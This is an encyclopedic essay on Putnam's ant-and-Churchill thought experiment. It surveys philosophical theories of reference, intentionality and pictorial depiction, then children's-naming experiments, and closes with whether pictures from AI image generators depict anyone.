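# Putnam's ant and the picture of Winston Churchill: what makes a mark, a thought or a machine's output represent something

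## Putnam's ant and the argument built on it

Putnam's ant is a thought experiment about representation, the relation in which one thing, such as a picture, a word or a thought, stands for another. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam opened *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with it, and philosophers of mind and language still use it to introduce the question of what makes one thing represent another.

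Putnam imagines an ant crawling over a patch of sand and leaving a line that, by pure chance, curves and crosses itself until it looks like a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. He expects most people to say, after a little thought, that the ant has not drawn a picture of Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, or even a picture of him, and it did not intend to depict him or even to make a line. A passer-by can see the line as Churchill, but Putnam concludes that the line "in itself" does not represent any one thing rather than another.

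Putnam (1926–2016) spent much of his career attacking divisions that other philosophers took for granted, including those between mind and body, the analytic and the synthetic, and fact and value (*Putnam, Hilary (1926–2016)*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017). In the *Preface*, Putnam (1981) says his book's main target is another such division, between objective and subjective views of truth. He thought most philosophers of the day held some version of a "copy" theory, on which a statement is true if and only if it corresponds to facts that do not depend on any mind. They also assumed that the only alternative was to treat truth as a matter of viewpoint.

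The ant is relevant here because a statement about Churchill can correspond to the facts only if some part of it stands for him. The book's first chapter examines what that takes. Its best-known argument, that we cannot all be brains in a vat, is part of a case against "metaphysical realism", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*. That argument needs a premise about causal connections between words and things, and the ant is one of the examples that make the premise attractive.

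### Representation, reference, depiction and intentionality

Representation is the broadest of the terms. A photograph of a dog called Fido, his name and a belief about him can all represent the same animal. Reference is the relation between a word or other sign and the thing or kind of thing it stands for. Depiction is the way pictures represent things. A portrait of Churchill depicts him, while his name refers to him without depicting him.

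In a footnote to the first chapter, *Brains in a vat*, Putnam limits "refer" and "represent" to relations with things that actually exist, including past and future things. In this sense, people can still refer to Churchill, who died in 1965, but not to Sherlock Holmes. Putnam sets aside a looser sense in which they can refer to Holmes too.

The restriction matters for Putnam's later conclusions. In *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (1992), which examines the whole chapter, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig gives the example of someone who says "The bald man in the corner is a spy" when the corner is empty. The speaker has referred to nobody in Putnam's sense, but has still thought something definite, with the same content it would have had if a bald man had been standing there. Someone can therefore fail to refer and still have something in mind. The ant's line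 neither refers to anything nor expresses a thought, so the distinction doesn't affect this first case. But Ludwig argues that Putnam's later conclusions need the broader sense, while Putnam's examples support only the narrower one.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. It has no special link with doing things on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and suggests picturing the mind as a bow that can aim its arrows at different targets. Beliefs, hopes, fears and memories all have intentionality. So do intentions in the everyday sense, since an intention to visit Dover is about Dover. Putnam's argument depends on the fact that these intentions are only one kind of intentional state among many.

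### The argument in steps

Putnam writes the argument as continuous prose. Broken into steps, it runs as follows.

1. The ant's line resembles Churchill and does not represent him. Resemblance is therefore not sufficient for representation.
2. The printed words "Winston Churchill" represent Churchill and do not resemble him in the way a picture does. Resemblance is therefore not necessary for representation.
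3. If an intelligent ant had drawn the line on purpose, the line would have represented Churchill. If a track had spelled out his name by accident, it would not have. Intention therefore looks like the missing ingredient.
4. Nobody can intend a mark to stand for Churchill without being able to think about Churchill.
5. A thought about Churchill already represents him. Intention therefore explains how marks represent only by relying on something else that represents.
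6. The original question now applies to thoughts. Either they represent by their own nature, or something further makes them represent.

Ludwig gives a sharper version of the first step. Suppose a person on the same beach deliberately traces a picture of Churchill, producing a line physically identical to the ant's. Only the person has made a picture of Churchill. Since the two lines are alike, whatever makes one of them a picture of him must lie outside the lines themselves. This version does not depend on how good the likeness is, and it works equally well for a written name.

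The first two steps leave open whether depiction requires resemblance. The printed name shows that a thing can represent Churchill without looking like him, but nobody would say that the name depicts him. Ludwig allows in a note that a drawing intended as a picture of Churchill probably needs some likeness to succeed, and that a straight line or a stick figure would not do. Resemblance could therefore be part of what makes something a picture of Churchill, even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing him in general. Theories of depiction differ on whether resemblance has this role.

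Step 3 rests on two variants of the story. In the first, Putnam supposes that the ant has seen Churchill, has the intelligence and skill to draw him, and produces the caricature intentionally. The line would then represent Churchill. In the second, an ordinary ant happens to trace the shape WINSTON CHURCHILL in the sand. Its track would not represent Churchill, though the same shape does in almost any book.

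If the ant accidentally traces the name "Winston Churchill", the name doesn't refer to Churchill either. English speakers have a settled practice of using that shape to refer to him, but the practice governs their uses of it, and nobody has used the shape in the sand. This blocks the reply that the original case raises a problem only for pictures, and that words escape it because a community has settled what they mean.

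The intelligent ant is less clear evidence, because Putnam changes several things about the ant at once: it has now seen Churchill, it can draw, and it has a purpose. The line could now represent Churchill as much because the ant has seen him as because it has a purpose. Putnam is therefore cautious, and writes only that intention may seem to be what is mainly necessary for representation.

### Why intention only moves the question

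If the intelligent ant's line represents Churchill because the ant intends it to, then the ant's intention must be about both the line and Churchill. But something must make that intention about Churchill rather than his brother, or about any man at all. If it is a further intention, that intention must also be about Churchill, which raises the same question. If it is something other than an intention, then intention is not the whole explanation. Putnam adds that the point also holds for silent speech, since a person who says "Winston Churchill" inwardly and intends the words to stand for Churchill must already be able to think of him.

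Drawings and names may well represent what their makers and users intend. But intention cannot explain representation in general, because an intention is itself a representation.

Philosophers distinguish between "derived" and "original" intentionality. A thing has derived intentionality when it is about something because someone uses or interprets it that way, as with the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of pictures, signposts and words. A thing has original intentionality when it is about something without depending on anyone's use or interpretation of it. On a widespread view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia associates with John Haugeland, John Searle and Jerry Fodor, sentences have derived intentionality and human minds have original intentionality.

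The ant's line has neither, but it could easily acquire the derived sort. If two walkers found the line and started using it in a game as Churchill, with the shell beside it as Stalin, the line would then stand for Churchill, although its shape had not changed.

Philosophers disagree about whether words get their reference from thought or the other way round. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm set out both views in *The Primacy of the Intentional* (1984). He held that "Pferd", the German word for horse, refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses. On the opposite view, which he attributed to most philosophers of language at the time, people can think about horses only because they have words that already refer to them. Chisholm objected that his opponents treat the tie between word and horse as impossible to explain further. But his own account leaves the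 notions of attributing, considering and endeavouring undefined, so on either view the representation that comes first still needs an account.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp contrast between original and derived intentionality. He argues that original intentionality is itself a product of natural selection, so human minds owe their aboutness to a process outside them, much as artefacts do. If Dennett is right, the two sorts of intentionality differ in degree. Philosophers who keep the contrast can still think that original intentionality has an explanation. Calling a thought's aboutness original means that no interpreter supplied it. The thought might still be about Churchill because of its causes, or because of what the thinker can do with it.

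### The inference to a non-physical mind

According to Putnam, some philosophers have reasoned that no physical object can, in itself, refer to one thing rather than another, just as the ant's line cannot. Thoughts obviously can, so these philosophers conclude that thoughts, and the minds that have them, must differ in nature from anything physical. On their view, a physical thing can have intentionality only derivatively, when a mind uses it.

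Putnam replies that this is too quick and that "just postulating mysterious powers of mind solves nothing". If it is puzzling how a line in the sand could be about Churchill, it is just as puzzling how an immaterial thought could be. Calling the thought immaterial doesn't explain how it comes to be about one man rather than another.

The inference also has a logical gap. It is obvious that thoughts refer, but the argument needs them to refer *in themselves*, apart from their causes and surroundings, because the first premise denies only that physical objects can do this. A physical state with the right history or connections might still refer. Anyone who wants to conclude that thoughts are non-physical must therefore argue separately that thoughts refer without such a history or connections, a claim Putnam goes on to deny.

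This line of reasoning is usually attributed to Franz Brentano, who wrote in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) that "every mental phenomenon includes something as object within itself". When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love, we love something. He added that no physical phenomenon shows anything similar. Chisholm gave the view its usual label, "Brentano's thesis", in his 1952 paper *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, where it is the claim that intentionality belongs only to the mental and so serves as a criterion of it.

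Brentano seems to have offered only a criterion for the mental, which is much weaker than a proof that the mind is non-physical. Dermot Moran, in *Brentano's Thesis* (1996), argues that Brentano never held that materialism was false or that mental events could not be physical. Brentano was classifying what appears in experience. By "physical phenomena" he meant qualities that appear in consciousness, such as a colour someone sees, and not brains or sand. Moran traces the stronger reading mainly to Chisholm and names Putnam, for a later book, among those who adopted it. The argument for a non-physical mind therefore should not rely on Brentano's authority.

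Its twentieth-century form concerns vocabulary. Chisholm argued that no description of behaviour, however long, can replace talk of what people believe and want, and he took this to support Brentano's thesis. The American logician W. V. Quine agreed that nobody can define such talk in other terms, but drew the opposite conclusion. He presented a choice: either treat talk of belief as indispensable and give up the view that everything is physical, or keep that view and treat such talk as having no scientific basis. Putnam's reply to the older argument suggests a third option, since a thing can be physical and still represent through its relations to other things.

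### Magical theories of reference

Putnam opposes any **magical theory of reference**, meaning a theory on which a sign or a mental item is necessarily connected with what it stands for, however it came about and whatever anyone does with it. The term alludes to a belief that he says is found in some traditions, that knowing someone's "true name" gives power over that person because the name is necessarily connected with its bearer. There is no reason to expect such power if a name belongs to its bearer only through context and convention. Someone who insisted that the ant's line had to be a picture of Churchill because of its shape alone would hold a magical theory of pictures.

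Few people believe that lines in sand represent an object by themselves, whatever caused them. Putnam's more controversial claim is that many philosophers believe this about mental images and inner words. He calls their view "a survival of magical thinking".

Ludwig finds a second complaint in the word "magical". On this reading, to say that thoughts refer by their nature is to refuse to give a theory, because it leaves out what makes them refer. In his view, causal theories of reference do no better at explaining this. They list the causal relations that hold when people refer to things, but do not explain why these relations would make a thought about something. Paul Schweizer makes a related charge in *External Reference and Residual Magic*. If Putnam relies on a speaker's intention to pick out the right cause from the many links in a causal chain, he relies on an inner state, and by his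 own argument inner states have no power to refer to things outside the head.

Both critics have a point about explanation, and Putnam has no finished theory to answer them with. Ludwig notes that by 1988 Putnam even denied that all cases of reference share a nature that science could describe. But his objection to necessary connections survives the criticism. A causal theory, unlike a magical one, allows that a mark or a thought with a different history could stand for something else or for nothing, which matches how people judge the ant's line.

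### Three conclusions of different strength

Putnam's story directly supports a modest conclusion, that this particular line is not about Churchill. It doesn't show that ants represent nothing. An ant finding its way home may have some internal state that stands for the direction of the nest, and the story doesn't address that. Nor does it show that the line is useless as evidence. A tracker could use it to work out where the ant had walked, just as one can work out a bird's path from its footprints. The line carries that information because the ant's walk caused it, and Churchill played no part in the walk.

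A broader conclusion is that no physical object is about anything *by itself*. The argument is that, for any drawing or inscription, one can imagine a duplicate that wind or water made by accident. Without the words "by itself", the conclusion would rule out representation by brains and machines alike. Several philosophers have tried to say which relations could give a physical thing intentionality. Fred Dretske started from the fact that a compass needle or a fuel gauge carries information because its position varies by law with what it measures. Ruth Millikan started from biological functions, arguing that a device can misrepresent only if there is something it is supposed to do. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* points out that, if such a project succeeded, things other than minds would in a sense have original intentionality. These accounts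 have well-known difficulties, and Dretske's has trouble explaining how a state can be wrong. But the ant example gives no reason to think that they must fail, because the ant's line has none of the relations to Churchill that they describe.

The most ambitious conclusion, which Putnam accepts, is that no mental item is about anything by itself either. The ant alone cannot establish this. We can describe the line in the sand completely without mentioning Churchill, and then ask what would make it a picture of him. Ludwig doubts that we can do the same with a thought. If people identify their own thoughts partly by what those thoughts are about, there may be no mental item that, like the line, can be described apart from what it represents and could have represented something else. Putnam therefore needs cases in which the same image or inner words occur in someone's mind but don't represent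 what they represent in ours.

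## Stains, portraits and photographs

Putnam relied on his readers' judgement that the ant's line is not a picture of Churchill. Theories of depiction can be used to test that judgement, because each has to explain why a surface in which people can see a face is only sometimes a picture of that face. Most of them support Putnam's judgement about the line, but for different reasons. Those reasons matter for two further cases, a photograph that nobody meant to take and an accidental mark that somebody later frames.

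### Resemblance

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) against the simple view that A depicts B if and only if A appreciably resembles B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) sets out his argument. Resemblance is reflexive, since everything resembles itself as closely as possible. It is also symmetric, since if a portrait resembles Churchill, Churchill resembles the portrait to the same degree. Representation is neither reflexive nor symmetric, because the portrait doesn't normally represent itself and Churchill doesn't represent the portrait. Goodman added that many pictures look more like other pictures, such as their own copies, than like their subjects, yet don't represent those other pictures.

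This supports Putnam without relying on what people would say about ants. If the line's likeness to Churchill were enough to make it a picture of him, Churchill would also be a picture of the line. The line would also depict every newspaper caricature of Churchill that it resembled, and it would presumably resemble those more closely than it resembled a living man.

Defenders of resemblance reply that no philosopher ever proposed the formula Goodman attacked. They use resemblance to explain what makes a representation *pictorial*, and rely on something else to explain why it is a representation at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the word "now", which refers to the time at which someone says it. Simultaneity is reflexive and symmetric and reference is neither, but simultaneity still helps explain how "now" refers to a particular time. Similarly, resemblance could distinguish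 a portrait of Churchill from a written description of him, even if it doesn't determine whom the portrait shows. On this view, the ant's line has the feature that makes representations pictorial, but it isn't a representation.

### Seeing-in and the standard of correctness

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim began with the viewer's experience. He held that people looking at a picture are aware of a marked surface and at the same time make out something in it that stands in front of, or behind, something else. He called this experience **seeing-in**, and it doesn't require a picture. Leonardo da Vinci recommended looking for landscapes, battles and grotesque faces in the stains on old walls, and anyone who finds them there has the experience Wollheim described, as does a walker who sees Churchill in the sand.

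Vision research suggests how we can see a surface and a scene in it at the same time, an experience called seeing-in. *Triangulating Depiction* (Marchetti, 2025) reviews a proposal by the psychologists Reinhard Niederée and Dieter Heyer that pictures give the visual system conflicting evidence. Shading, perspective and overlapping shapes indicate depth, but the two eyes' views show no difference in depth, which indicates a flat surface. On their account, the visual system forms separate representations of the surface and the scene, which then interact. Marchetti acknowledges that the psychology of seeing-in applies equally to faces in clouds and on stained walls, so it can't by itself explain what makes something a picture.

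Wollheim argued that depiction also needs a **standard of correctness**, which determines which of the things people can see in a surface is the one it depicts. He imagined a community whose members often see things in surfaces. Someone marks a surface to get the others to see a bison in it. If they can, the community begins to treat seeing a bison there as correct, and seeing something else, or nothing, as incorrect. From then on, the surface represents a bison. In Wollheim's view, the maker's intention sets the standard, provided that the maker succeeds in carrying it out.

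The philosopher of art Michael Newall, in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, uses two cases to explain why theories like Wollheim's need such a standard. In one, a chance stain on a wall looks like some object. In the other, Newall sees the face of a friend in a portrait by the Florentine painter Pontormo. Seeing-in occurs both times, but the stain depicts nothing, and the portrait depicts the nobleman who sat for it. The theory that results is a definition with two conditions. For a surface X to depict an object Y, both must hold, and nothing more is needed:

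(i) people who look at X can see Y in it, and

(ii) whoever made X intended them to see Y there.

The portrait fails condition (ii) as a picture of the friend because Pontormo intended viewers to see the nobleman. The stain fails the same condition because it has no maker. Viewers can see Churchill in the ant's line, so it meets condition (i), but it fails condition (ii) because the ant didn't intend anyone to see anything.

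The definition therefore matches Putnam's conclusion, and it also explains a difference between the line and the portrait. A visitor who insists that the Pontormo shows Newall's friend is wrong about the painting, but a walker who sees a walrus in the sand where others see Churchill is not wrong, because nothing makes either reading the correct one.

These conditions also give a sensible result for failed attempts. Suppose Putnam's intelligent ant had set out to draw a teapot and clumsily produced the caricature of Churchill. The line would depict neither, because nobody can see a teapot in it and the ant did not intend anyone to see Churchill. However, condition (ii) assumes that the maker can already think about Y.

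### Communication and convention

Some philosophers require more of the maker than an intention that viewers see something. They draw on Paul Grice, who analysed what speakers mean in terms of intentions that speakers want their hearers to recognise. In Catharine Abell's account, for example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a likeness between a picture and an object helps determine what the picture depicts only if the maker intended the likeness, intended it to bring the object to viewers' minds, and intended this to happen partly because viewers recognise that intention. This explains why some features of a picture don't affect what it depicts. A cartoonist who draws Churchill in blue ink wants viewers to attend to the outline and not the colour, so the drawing doesn't show a blue man.

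Blumson (2014) defends a similar analysis in *Depiction and Intention* and agrees with Putnam about the ant. Blumson also explains why people might still be tempted to call the line a picture. If an ant accidentally traces an English sentence, the sentence has a conventional meaning, though the ant means nothing by it. Similarly, the line may have a shape that is standard for caricatures of Churchill. If it happened to look like a politician whom cartoonists had no standard way of drawing, nothing would make it a picture of that politician.

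Intention is not enough either. Blumson imagines a madman who scribbles on a page, convinced that viewers will recognise a mountain landscape in Tibet. The scribble doesn't depict Tibet, so Blumson's analysis requires that the maker's intention succeed.

A harder objection is that a picture may show something its maker did not have in mind. A sentence can mean something other than what the speaker meant, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to see why the same shouldn't be true of pictures. If it is, established ways of using marks could determine what a picture shows, even against its maker's wishes. That would weaken Wollheim's account, but it wouldn't show that the ant's line depicts Churchill, because the ant isn't using any system of marks.

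Goodman went further and denied that intention settles what a picture denotes, in the sense that a name denotes its bearer or a portrait its sitter. Wittgenstein had said that intention makes a portrait a picture of a particular person. Goodman granted that intentions usually play a part in setting up symbol systems, but they also play a part in building bridges, and people can study a bridge without asking what its builders were thinking. He held that a picture's denotation depends only on the arrangement of colours on its surface and the rules of its symbol system.

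The implication for the ant's line is unclear. The line would denote Churchill if it belonged to a system whose rules pair that shape with him, so the theory needs a criterion for which system, if any, a mark belongs to. The natural answer is that a mark belongs to a system when people use it as part of that system, and nobody has used the ant's line.

Goodman's theory also has trouble with ordinary portraits. If a picture denotes whatever fits it under the rules, a portrait of Churchill also portrays his double, and an inaccurate portrait of Churchill may fail to portray him at all. Goodman never gave an example of a rule that pairs pictures with the things they denote. The artist's intention more easily explains how a bad likeness can still be a portrait of one particular man.

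### A stout man with a cigar

Even if the line is not a picture of Churchill, it might still be a picture of a stout man with a cigar. John Hyman's theory of depiction gives this suggestion some support. Hyman borrows the German logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between the **sense** of an expression and its **reference**. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it in different ways. Two portraits can likewise have the same reference but different senses. Kramskoy's 1873 portrait of Tolstoy shows a dark-haired man sitting in a black smock, and Repin's 1901 portrait shows a grey-haired man standing in a white one.

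Hyman uses resemblance to explain only the sense. His theory relies on an object's "occlusion shape", the two-dimensional cross-section of the cone of light between the object and a viewer's eye. A round coin seen at an angle has an elliptical occlusion shape. According to Hyman, any part of a picture that depicts an object has exactly that object's occlusion shape, as seen from the picture's implied point of view, so an oval can be a better picture of a tilted coin than a circle. The artist's intention has no role in this correspondence, but it normally fixes the reference. Viewers can see that a silhouette shows, say, a girl or a cat because they can recognise things by their shapes.

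The ant's line has much of what this theory requires for a sense, because it outlines regions with the occlusion shapes of a heavy face and a cigar, and viewers will recognise a man. But nothing fixes a reference for it. One could therefore say that the line shows a stout man but no particular man, much as an illustration in a bird guide shows a robin but no particular robin.

The shapes match too many things to determine what they represent. An ellipse in the sand matches a tilted coin and an elliptical brooch seen from the front equally well. The outline of a stout man is also the outline of a statue of one, or of a flat cardboard figure. Most viewers will see a man, but that may only reflect what they are used to recognising.

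In *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction*, Terrone argues that pictures need a standard of correctness for the kinds of thing they depict as well as for individuals. He uses Wollheim's example of a sixteenth-century engraving in which some art historians saw a dog asleep at a saint's feet. The animal is a lamb, and Wollheim held that the engraver's intention sets the standard that makes it one. By the same reasoning, the ant's line would need a standard even to depict a stout man, and the ant supplies none.

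Terrone distinguishes an *image*, which gives viewers the experience of a three-dimensional scene, from a *picture*, which also has a standard of correctness. Portraits of identical twins in the same pose against the same background can be one image but two pictures, because each portrays a different twin. In these terms, the ant's line is an image, like the inkblots in a Rorschach test, but not a picture of anything.

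Terrone's view fits better with the fact that a walker who sees a walrus in the line is not wrong. But Putnam also claims that the line in itself represents no one thing rather than another, and Hyman's distinction shows where this claim is most open to dispute. Philosophers who think that shape alone can give a mark a pictorial sense may say that the line shows a man, but they have no reason to add that it shows Churchill.

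### The photograph nobody meant to take

So far, the ant's line seems to lack an intention behind it, but photographs suggest that something else could take the place of intention. Newall points out that snapshots often show things their takers never noticed, such as a passer-by or a relative whose head bobs up. Even a photograph taken by accident depicts whatever the lens was facing, provided it is in focus. Viewers can see that thing in the photograph, but because nobody intended them to, the photograph depicts nothing under the two-part definition.

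Robert Hopkins, who accepts the intention condition, replies that the relevant intention is the camera designer's. The designer intends the camera, when it works properly, to depict whatever is in front of it, even if the operator presses the button by accident. Newall even finds some support for Hopkins in Louis Daguerre's English patent of 1839, which describes "the spontaneous reproduction of all the images received in the focus" of a camera obscura.

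Newall, however, is not persuaded that a camera designer's intentions determine what photographs depict. Adults and children in every culture understand photographs in the same way, though hardly any of them know what the designer intended. And if Daguerre had intended cameras to depict only what their operators meant to depict, Newall thinks, people would still understand accidental photographs exactly as they do now. Blumson describes a case that is even harder for this view to explain, in which bits of matter collide in space and form a camera that happens to take photographs at regular intervals. The camera has no designer, but its photographs still seem to depict things.

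In Newall's own account, what a photograph shows depends on what was in front of the lens. If no dog had been there, the photograph would not have shown one. Photographs are therefore reliable evidence of what was there, whatever anyone intended, and people use them mainly as records.

Drawings and paintings, unlike photographs, reliably convey only what their makers mean them to convey. Newall discusses Rembrandt's *Bathsheba*, from which some medical researchers have inferred that the model, Hendrickje Stoffels, had breast cancer. If she did, and Rembrandt copied the telltale shape without knowing what it was, Newall holds that the painting depicts a shape typical of cancer but not the cancer itself. A photograph of Stoffels would have depicted the tumour, but painters omit, invent and improve, so viewers can't rely on a detail the painter did not understand.

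This gives him one rule for both kinds of picture: the standard of correctness depends on what the method used to make a picture can reliably convey about its subject. The standard for a drawing is what the maker intends to show, and for a photograph it is what was in front of the camera.

Newall considers the rule "something like a convention", since communities could in principle adopt a different one. Painters could let a popular vote decide what each of their works depicts. Photographers could take pictures at random, file them by what they look like, and exhibit a photograph of a suitably shaped cloud as a picture of a horse. He thinks no actual community has done so because it would make pictures much less useful.

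The ant's line also fails this test, since it would have been the same if Churchill had never lived. The fumbled photograph, however, would have been different if something else had been in front of the lens. This causal link can explain why the photograph depicts something and the line doesn't. Intention can't, because neither the ant nor the person with the camera intended to make a picture.

This bears on Putnam's argument that appealing to intention only moves the question to how thoughts represent things, because the link between a photograph and its subject need not depend on anybody's thoughts. People still have a role in Newall's explanation, since their tacit agreement to treat photographs as records makes the causal link the standard for what a photograph represents.

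Blumson denies that the fumbled photograph is a depiction unless someone later adopts it, for instance by putting it in an album. He considers analysing drawings and photographs separately, but rejects this because of footprints. An analysis that combined causation with resemblance would count a footprint as a depiction, because a foot caused it and it looks like a foot. Yet the likeness is incidental, since the print would be a sign of the foot even if it looked quite different. He concludes that an unadopted accidental photograph represents its subject only in the way a footprint does, and admits that this is counterintuitive. But his disagreement with Newall is about the boundaries of depiction. Both accept that the photograph carries a trace of its subject, whereas the ant's line carries no trace of Churchill.

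### Putting the line in a frame

If a walker takes a plaster cast of the line, hangs it on a wall and labels it "Churchill", Blumson's account implies that the cast is now a picture of him. An artist can display a piece of driftwood so that the audience notices its likeness to a spade and realises that the artist wants them to. If the sea happens to arrange driftwood into a written warning of a tsunami, someone can warn others just by leaving it in place. In both driftwood cases, the intention comes from the person who finds the wood.

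Blumson says much the same about the ancient painter Apelles, who was struggling to paint the lather on a horse's mouth and flung his sponge at the picture in frustration. The sponge left exactly the mark he wanted. In Blumson's view, Apelles depicted the lather by deciding to leave the mark there, not by throwing the sponge.

The two-part definition can allow for this if "maker" includes people who select and present a mark as well as those who produce it. The likeness had no role while the ant was crawling, but it now helps the line depict Churchill, because viewers can see him in it. A shell could also stand for Churchill if two walkers agreed that it did, but it wouldn't depict him, since viewers can't see him in a shell. Viewers might equally see someone's uncle in the line, and another walker could frame a second cast as a portrait of the uncle. The two casts would then look the same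 but have different subjects, like the portraits of the twins.

Saying that the line looks like Churchill wouldn't make it a picture, because the speaker has reported a likeness without using the line as a picture. Photographing the line wouldn't make it one either, because by Newall's rule the photograph depicts a line in the sand.

Terrone allows whole communities to do what the walker does. When nobody knows what the maker of an old picture intended, historians and viewers settle on a standard from the evidence they have. Terrone regards this as a realistic version of the popular vote, and holds that the standard now in force counts, even if it differs from the original. His example is the dispute over a Van Gogh painting of shoes. Martin Heidegger took the shoes to be a peasant's, and the art historian Meyer Schapiro took them to be Van Gogh's own. All of Terrone's examples had a maker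 with intentions, but if a community can replace a mark's lost standard, it is hard to see why it couldn't give a standard to a mark that never had one.

Young children sometimes decide what their own marks represent only after making them. *Emergence of representation in drawing* found that two- and three-year-olds tended to give representational meanings, such as "an airplane", to angular curves they had just scribbled, and to call smooth curves something like "a line". Unlike found marks, these were drawn by the children who interpreted them.

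### What people call an accidental shape

Putnam's claim about what most people would say is partly psychological. In 1998, the psychologists Gelman and Ebeling showed people, including children as young as two, simple drawings that looked roughly like familiar things. They told some participants that a character had made the shape on purpose and others that it was an accident. In one pair of stories, John either used paint to make something for his teacher or spilled some paint on the floor. Participants were more likely to call the shape, for example, "a man" if they believed it was deliberate, and more likely to say something like "paint" if they believed it was an accident.

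Hartley and Allen (2015), in *Is children's naming and drawing of pictures mediated by representational intentions?*, repeated the experiment with four of the original drawings and almost the same stories. They tested 32 typically developing children aged two and three, 32 aged four and five, and 20 autistic children aged four to sixteen. Half of each group heard only stories about deliberate shapes, and the other half only stories about accidents. After each story, the experimenter showed the drawing and asked, "what is this?" The table gives the average number of drawings, out of four, that children named by shape.

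| Group | Made on purpose | Made by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 2–3 | 3.44 | 1.88 |
| Ages 4–5 | 3.50 | 2.06 |
| Autistic children | 2.20 | 2.10 |

The story made a large difference to both typically developing groups and no significant difference to the autistic children. Hartley and Allen link this to the difficulty many autistic children have in understanding other people's intentions. They also caution that a general developmental delay could explain the result, and that some of the children may not have understood the stories.

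They then asked the children to copy each drawing. Five-year-olds who believed a shape was deliberate more often drew the thing it resembled, for instance by giving a face a proper smile, instead of copying the marks exactly. They did this for an average of 1.75 of the four drawings, compared with 0.62 among those who had heard about accidents. Three- and four-year-olds showed no reliable difference.

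Even the typically developing children who heard about accidents named the shape about half the time. The experiment shows that what small children are told about a shape's origin affects what they call it, but it does not show that they share Putnam's verdict. Naming the shape may not mean they disagree with him either, since calling a splash "a man" can be a short way of saying what it looks like.

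Bloom and Markson (1998), in *Intention and Analogy in Children's Naming of Pictorial Representations*, propose that shape matters to children because it is usually a good sign of what someone meant to represent. In one task, three- and four-year-olds drew pairs of similar things, such as a balloon and a lollipop, and later named the drawings correctly even though their shapes were almost impossible to tell apart. But the children may simply have remembered which colour they had used for each drawing. *Children's Picture Interpretation* (Armitage and Allen, 2015) describes a replication that kept the colours constant, in which children did no better than chance.

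In other experiments, people often judged drawings by their appearance. Browne and Woolley had a puppet announce that it would draw a bear and then produce something that looked like, say, a rabbit. Asked what to call the drawing, 84% of four-year-olds and 94% of seven-year-olds went by its appearance, as did adults. Richert and Lillard told children about Luna, a troll doll from a land without animals, who drew something that looked like a fish. Like Putnam's ant, Luna had never come across the thing her drawing looked like. When asked whether she had drawn a fish, children did not take her ignorance into account until about the age of eight. Armitage and Allen note that younger children may have taken the question to be about what the drawing looked like.

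To find out when people rely on each cue, Armitage and Allen tested 151 children aged three to six, and later adults. An experimenter set out, for example, a blue duck, a pink duck and a teddy bear, and announced that she would photograph or draw the blue duck. When the picture came out grey, and so matched both ducks, participants tended to say it was the blue duck, which she had chosen. When it came out pink, they tended to say it was the pink duck. Armitage and Allen conclude that both children and adults go by appearance first, and by intention only when appearance doesn't settle the matter.

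This design can't separate intention from causation for photographs, because the duck the experimenter meant to photograph was also the duck in front of the camera. She would have to try to photograph one duck and photograph the other by mistake.

Since the ant's line is a *recognisable* caricature, these results suggest that many people would call it Churchill at first sight. Putnam predicted only what they would say after a little thought. The experiments on accidental shapes asked children only to name and copy the shapes, not to consider whether an accidental shape is really a picture of what it resembles.

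## Pictures made by AI image generators

Putnam's ant did not intend its line to show Churchill, and his face played no part in causing the line. With an AI image generator, photographs of a particular man may have shaped the face that appears, even if the user had no particular man in mind. Such pictures are therefore a good test of whether depiction depends on intention or on causes.

### From noise to a face

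A text-to-image system makes a picture from a written prompt. Many of these systems are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random visual noise to an enormous number of captioned pictures from the internet and adjusts the model to get better at using the captions to predict which noise to remove. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, treating the prompt as if it were the caption of a picture hidden underneath. The same prompt gives a different picture if the starting noise is different.

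An image generator trained on enough captioned photographs of Churchill learns to associate his name with his face and can then produce a new picture of him, usually without copying any one photograph. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many images this takes. The researchers prompted three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model, for pictures of people and art styles that appeared more or less often in the training data. The models began to produce recognisable imitations at between 200 and 600 training images. Training new models with and without a given person's photographs would have cost too much, so the estimate assumes that one face is about as easy to learn as another.

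### Three prompts

Suppose an AI image generator produces three pictures that all look like Churchill. For the *speech picture*, the user types "Winston Churchill making a speech". For the *statesman picture*, the user types "a stout wartime statesman with a cigar" and is thinking of nobody in particular. For the *unprompted picture*, the user leaves the prompt empty.

If the user counts as the maker, then on the maker's-intention standard a picture depicts Churchill only if the user meant viewers to see him in it. On a causal standard, what a picture depicts depends on where the information in it came from. Newall attributes a standard of this kind to the philosopher Dominic Lopes. Another view, which Masotti calls "depictive eliminativism" in *Depiction and synthetic images* (2026), is that AI-generated pictures don't depict anything.

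| Picture | Maker's intention | Causal standard | Eliminativism | How close to the ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Depicts Churchill | Depicts Churchill, if images of him shaped the face | Depicts nothing | Furthest: the user wanted the likeness, and the training data explain it |
| Statesman | Depicts a statesman, but no particular one | Depicts Churchill, on the same condition | Depicts nothing | Closer: nobody wanted the likeness, but it is no coincidence |
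| Unprompted | Depicts nothing | Depicts Churchill, on the same condition | Depicts nothing | Closest, if images of Churchill played no part |

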